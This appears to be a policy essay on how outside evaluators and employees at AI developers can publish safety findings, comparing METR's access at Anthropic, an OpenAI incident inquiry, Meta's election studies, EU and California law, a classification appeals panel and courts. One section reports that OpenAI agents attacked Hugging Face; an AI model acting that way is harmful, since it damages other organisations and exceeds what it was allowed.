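In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.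 By 8 October its position appeared to have softened.

A week later Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR was in the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators are meant to see safety information too sensitive to publish, and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

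| Tier | Access | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third, METR only | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so a finding about a nerve-agent filter would have gone to an evaluator that needed permission to publish. Anthropic did say it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

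In the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists as customer data, information covered by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. CNA describes the same three as off limits to METR, in which case METR would rarely have any such material to redact. Without revealing what Anthropic removed, METR may describe the type of material and argue that the removal was unjustified.

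METR therefore has the final say on its conclusions and Anthropic on which evidence appears. The right to object puts some pressure on Anthropic, but if the two disagree publicly about a redacted passage, readers can't tell who is right. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, which is true of their conclusions. The October terms allow fewer redactions than the terms for METR's November publications, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Those terms may be broader because the work had begun in August.

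Outside evaluators have these rights, but employees do not. If an Anthropic researcher and a METR evaluator made the same discovery, the evaluator could publish it, but the researcher would need permission. She could tell METR, because UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues in alignment research. But METR might be busy with other work, and she would have no say in how it presented hers. Anthropic would also have to keep allowing such conversations. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR.

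### How independent an evaluator can be

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Its criteria exclude organisations that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but every evaluator depends on it for access. METR has openly acknowledged the effect of such dependence. In its pilot study of four companies in early 2026, it offered them a "silent exit" option and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It was firmer about publication, and sent the companies a draft one week ahead explicitly as a notice and not a request for approval.

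Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, so their position is far more secure than METR's. But unlike METR, examiners normally keep their findings confidential. A publication right would need both the examiners' security and METR's freedom to publish, and no arrangement at a frontier developer yet combines them.

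The companies have also looked for ways to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors. One proposal under discussion was to have company employees observe embedded teams at work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Either would make leaks less likely, but an employee with doubts about a model will probably say less if a colleague from the legal department is in the room, and METR had asked for private interviews with staff. A ban on working for rivals would make it harder to compare companies. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, so readers should at least learn about such conditions.

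### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's terms were tighter when METR and Redwood Research investigated how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators, who published their report in August 2026, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, after noticing gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, The Indian Express reports. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

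OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Both groups said that, apart from these changes, the report had lost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. They defended the findings and spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end.

Critics objected that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that nobody should call the report independent. They also complained that the investigators could answer only a fixed list of seven questions about events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators relied on free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000 at public prices, and would need the company's goodwill to be invited back after the next incident.

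There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed a conclusion, and the published findings were unflattering. But METR and Redwood said they worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A company has less need for a veto when the people writing the report are already considering how it will react. The fixed questions may have mattered even more than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction but may never notice that nobody asked whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

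*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. An EU code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. An employee who has worked on a filter for a year, by contrast, already knows where the data are. An evaluator ruling on her paper needs to see at least as much as she did.

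### The Facebook election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, let outside academics study how its platforms affected the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group. The academics took no money from the company and had final control over the content of the papers. Meta could object only on limited grounds, such as users' privacy. Formally, the academics had nearly everything a publication right would give an employee.

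The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, he judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics had to rely on them to explain what data existed, which made it hard to request tables they didn't know had been compiled.

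The academics' control over the text did not protect them from changes to the feed they were studying, as a later dispute showed. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months while others kept Facebook's usual feed. The change had little measurable effect on users' political attitudes. In 2024 another team pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the usual feed, so the comparison might have made the ordinary algorithm look more harmless than it was.

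Unlike the academics, who could publish but couldn't see everything, an employee can see a great deal but can't publish without a publication right. Her knowledge would be much less useful if the company could cut off her access as soon as it suspected she was writing a paper.

### A regulator

European lawmakers have dealt with the problem of access by letting regulators order companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher can apply to the national regulator for data to study systemic risks, such as harm to children, or to evaluate the measures against them. If she meets the conditions, the regulator requires the company to provide the data.

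The company then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, such as letting the researcher work with the data in a secure room. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. The researcher must promise to publish her results free of charge within a reasonable time.

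This procedure settles disputes about secrecy before the research starts, so the company has to raise any objection to the data before anyone knows whether the result will embarrass it. A similar rule for AI companies could have staff register a safety study at the outset and have any trade secret claims settled then. But it would miss accidental discoveries, like the engineer's measurement of a filter that switches off under heavy load.

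Article 40 wouldn't help an employee directly, because it requires researchers to belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. Enforcement can also take much longer than 15 days. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which another paragraph of Article 40 covers.

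California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach, letting a developer redact the documents it must publish, such as its safety framework, on its own initiative. The redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

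Under that rule, the company first decides what to redact and can release the document without outside approval. Because the original is kept, the attorney general could later compare the two versions and take action if a redaction had no proper ground. But no official has to check, and a reader who suspects the company of using "trade secret" to hide something embarrassing has no right to a ruling. The rule covers the company's own documents and gives employees no protection. A drafter could extend it to employees' papers and let the author demand a review of any cut within a fixed time.

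A regulator can probably decide whether forty questions about nerve agents are dangerous to publish. Deciding whether a warning about loss of control is sound would be much harder, because, as Cotra observes, companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. A regulator would do better to rule only on the reason for secrecy and leave the merits of the finding to other researchers. The regulator also depends on a government that may want its national AI companies to succeed, or may dislike one of them.

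### A standing panel

In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel has decided disputes about official secrets since the 1990s. Its members are senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the national security adviser's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Members of the public can appeal to it when an agency refuses to declassify a document. Its decisions bind the agencies, unlike the biosecurity board's votes on the bird flu papers, but an agency head can appeal to the president.

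The panel has often overruled agencies. Over roughly its first two decades, it released at least some additional text in around 70 per cent of the documents it decided, according to the annual reports of the office that supports it. People appeal over documents that they think an agency has wrongly withheld, so the figure can't be applied to all secrets. Many of the documents are also decades old, and a memo about a Cold War crisis is easier to release than the design of a model now in use. Still, the panel's members come from agencies that keep secrets themselves, and they often disagreed with the agency that had refused, which suggests that officials judge a document differently when they have no stake in it.

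Government employees can use the panel too. An official who may lawfully see a classified document can challenge its classification, and agencies must ensure that nobody punishes her for doing so. The agency should answer within 60 days. If she has heard nothing after 120 days, she can take the case to the panel. The information stays classified until somebody decides otherwise, even if the agency misses its deadline.

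The panel is slow. It has had a backlog of hundreds of appeals, and some people have waited years for a decision. A historian can tolerate such a delay, but a finding about a chatbot may be obsolete by the time the panel reviews it.

An AI panel would also be harder to staff. The officials on the classification panel all work for the same government, but an engineer from Google DeepMind could hardly rule on an Anthropic training method. Academics and former employees would need to understand the technology, hold no shares in a developer and not be hoping to work for one soon, which probably leaves a small pool. The panel could assign two or three members to each case so that fewer people see each secret, and the company could object to a member with a conflict of interest.

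### A court

Courts are the most independent adjudicators, because judges don't need the company's permission to see relevant evidence and the company can't exclude them from future cases. A court can order both sides to produce evidence, read trade secrets under seal and appoint its own expert. The whistleblower bills use courts mainly to compensate people for retaliation, after a complaint to the Labor Department, but a dispute over publication would usually reach a judge before the paper was published.

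The judge would first decide whether to forbid publication until the trial. American judges generally consider how likely the company is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, which side would suffer greater hardship, and where the public interest lies. A contract like xAI's, in which the employee agrees that a breach causes irreparable injury, makes it easier for the company to show irreparable harm. If the judge grants the order, the paper may wait a year or more for a final judgment. If the judge refuses, the researcher can publish, and the company can then only seek compensation for the lost secret.

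Courts have occasionally decided cases very quickly. In 1971 the US government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days after the first temporary order halting publication.

In 1979, by contrast, a judge blocked publication in a case about a technical hazard. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to run an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information, and the article came out.

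An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement is in a weaker position than the newspapers and the magazine, which hadn't signed one. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A private employer wouldn't necessarily get the same remedy, but few researchers can afford to test that in court, and even one who expects to win may be unable to pay a lawyer for two years.

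### The default rule

Since every adjudicator except the company may take months, the default rule can matter as much as the final decision. To see how, suppose a disputed paper has probability p of being a valid finding that should be released and 1 − p of being a secret that should not. Each month's delay to a valid finding does harm D, and wrongly releasing a secret does harm L. The adjudicator takes T months and always decides correctly.

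Expected cost of waiting = p × D × T

Expected cost of publishing at once = (1 − p) × L

Waiting for a ruling has a lower expected cost than publishing at once if T is less than (1 − p)L ÷ (pD), where T is the number of months the adjudicator takes, p is the probability that the finding qualifies as a protected disclosure, L is the cost of losing a secret that should have been kept, and D is the cost of each month's delay to a finding that qualifies. As an invented example, suppose that p is 0.7, L is $14 million and D is $1 million. Publishing at once then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $14 million, or $4.2 million. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.7 × $1 million, or $0.7 million, a month, so it costs less only if the adjudicator takes less than six months.

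A deadline can therefore reverse the answer. The answer also depends on what happens when the adjudicator misses the deadline. In the last two rows of the table, the adjudicator decides at the end of the third month in 60 per cent of cases and reaches no decision in the other 40 per cent.

| Rule | Cost of delay | Cost of lost secrets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | $4.2m | $4.2m |
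| Wait for a decision, which takes 12 months | $8.4m | 0 | $8.4m |
| Wait for a decision, which takes 3 months | $2.1m | 0 | $2.1m |
| Wait 3 months, then publish if there is no decision | $2.1m | $1.7m | $3.8m |
| Wait 3 months, then treat silence as a refusal that lasts until month 24 | $8.0m | 0 | $8.0m |

The deadline achieves almost nothing if missing it counts as a refusal, because the valid findings that the adjudicator never reaches stay hidden for two years. If a missed deadline instead allows publication, the total is slightly lower than for publishing at once, but only if the adjudicator meets the deadline at least half the time.

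If silence means refusal, the company gains by sending incomplete files and asking for extensions. Making silence mean publication gives it a strong reason to hand over the evidence quickly. Under either rule, the company's own costs differ from those in the table, because it bears the $14 million loss but hardly any of the cost of delay. If the choice were its own, it would wait for a decision however long that took.

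The result changes if the disputed material is dangerous. If the paper might contain a method that could help someone make a nerve agent, and wrongly releasing it would cost $1 billion, then with the other numbers unchanged, publishing immediately would have an expected cost of $300 million. Waiting would be cheaper for any delay of up to about 36 years. Automatic publication after three months would cost about $122 million, mostly from cases the adjudicator hadn't decided by then. The judge in the *Progressive* case made essentially the same comparison without numbers.

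All of this depends on figures that nobody knows. The monthly cost of delay also changes over time. For the Welsh paper, it would be high while the filter was broken and fall once the company fixed it, although parents, customers and regulators might still want to know how long the flaw had lasted. The model adds a company's lost profits to the public's injuries as if they were the same kind of loss. Someone who thinks a poisoning matters more than its price in dollars will want a larger D or L, depending on whether delay or publication is more likely to cause it.

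Adjudicators make mistakes too, and a short deadline may cause more of them. If an adjudicator with three months wrongly cleared one secret in five, the $2.1 million in the third row would rise to about $2.9 million, still well below the cost of waiting a year for a perfect decision. Refusing valid findings would raise the cost further.

The numbers support a different default rule for each kind of objection. If the company's only objection is commercial, the author could publish after a few months unless the adjudicator has upheld the claim. If the company objects that some of the material is dangerous, the author could publish the rest while that part waits for a decision, and the case could go to a judge if the adjudicator misses the deadline. Companies would then be tempted to describe every trade secret as a public danger. To limit this, an expert panel could check within a few days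 whether the claimed danger was at least plausible, which is a much smaller job than deciding the whole dispute. The check would catch a company that called its customer statistics a weapons risk. It would be less useful against Anthropic's "roadmap" argument, which is plausible but also serves the company's commercial interests.
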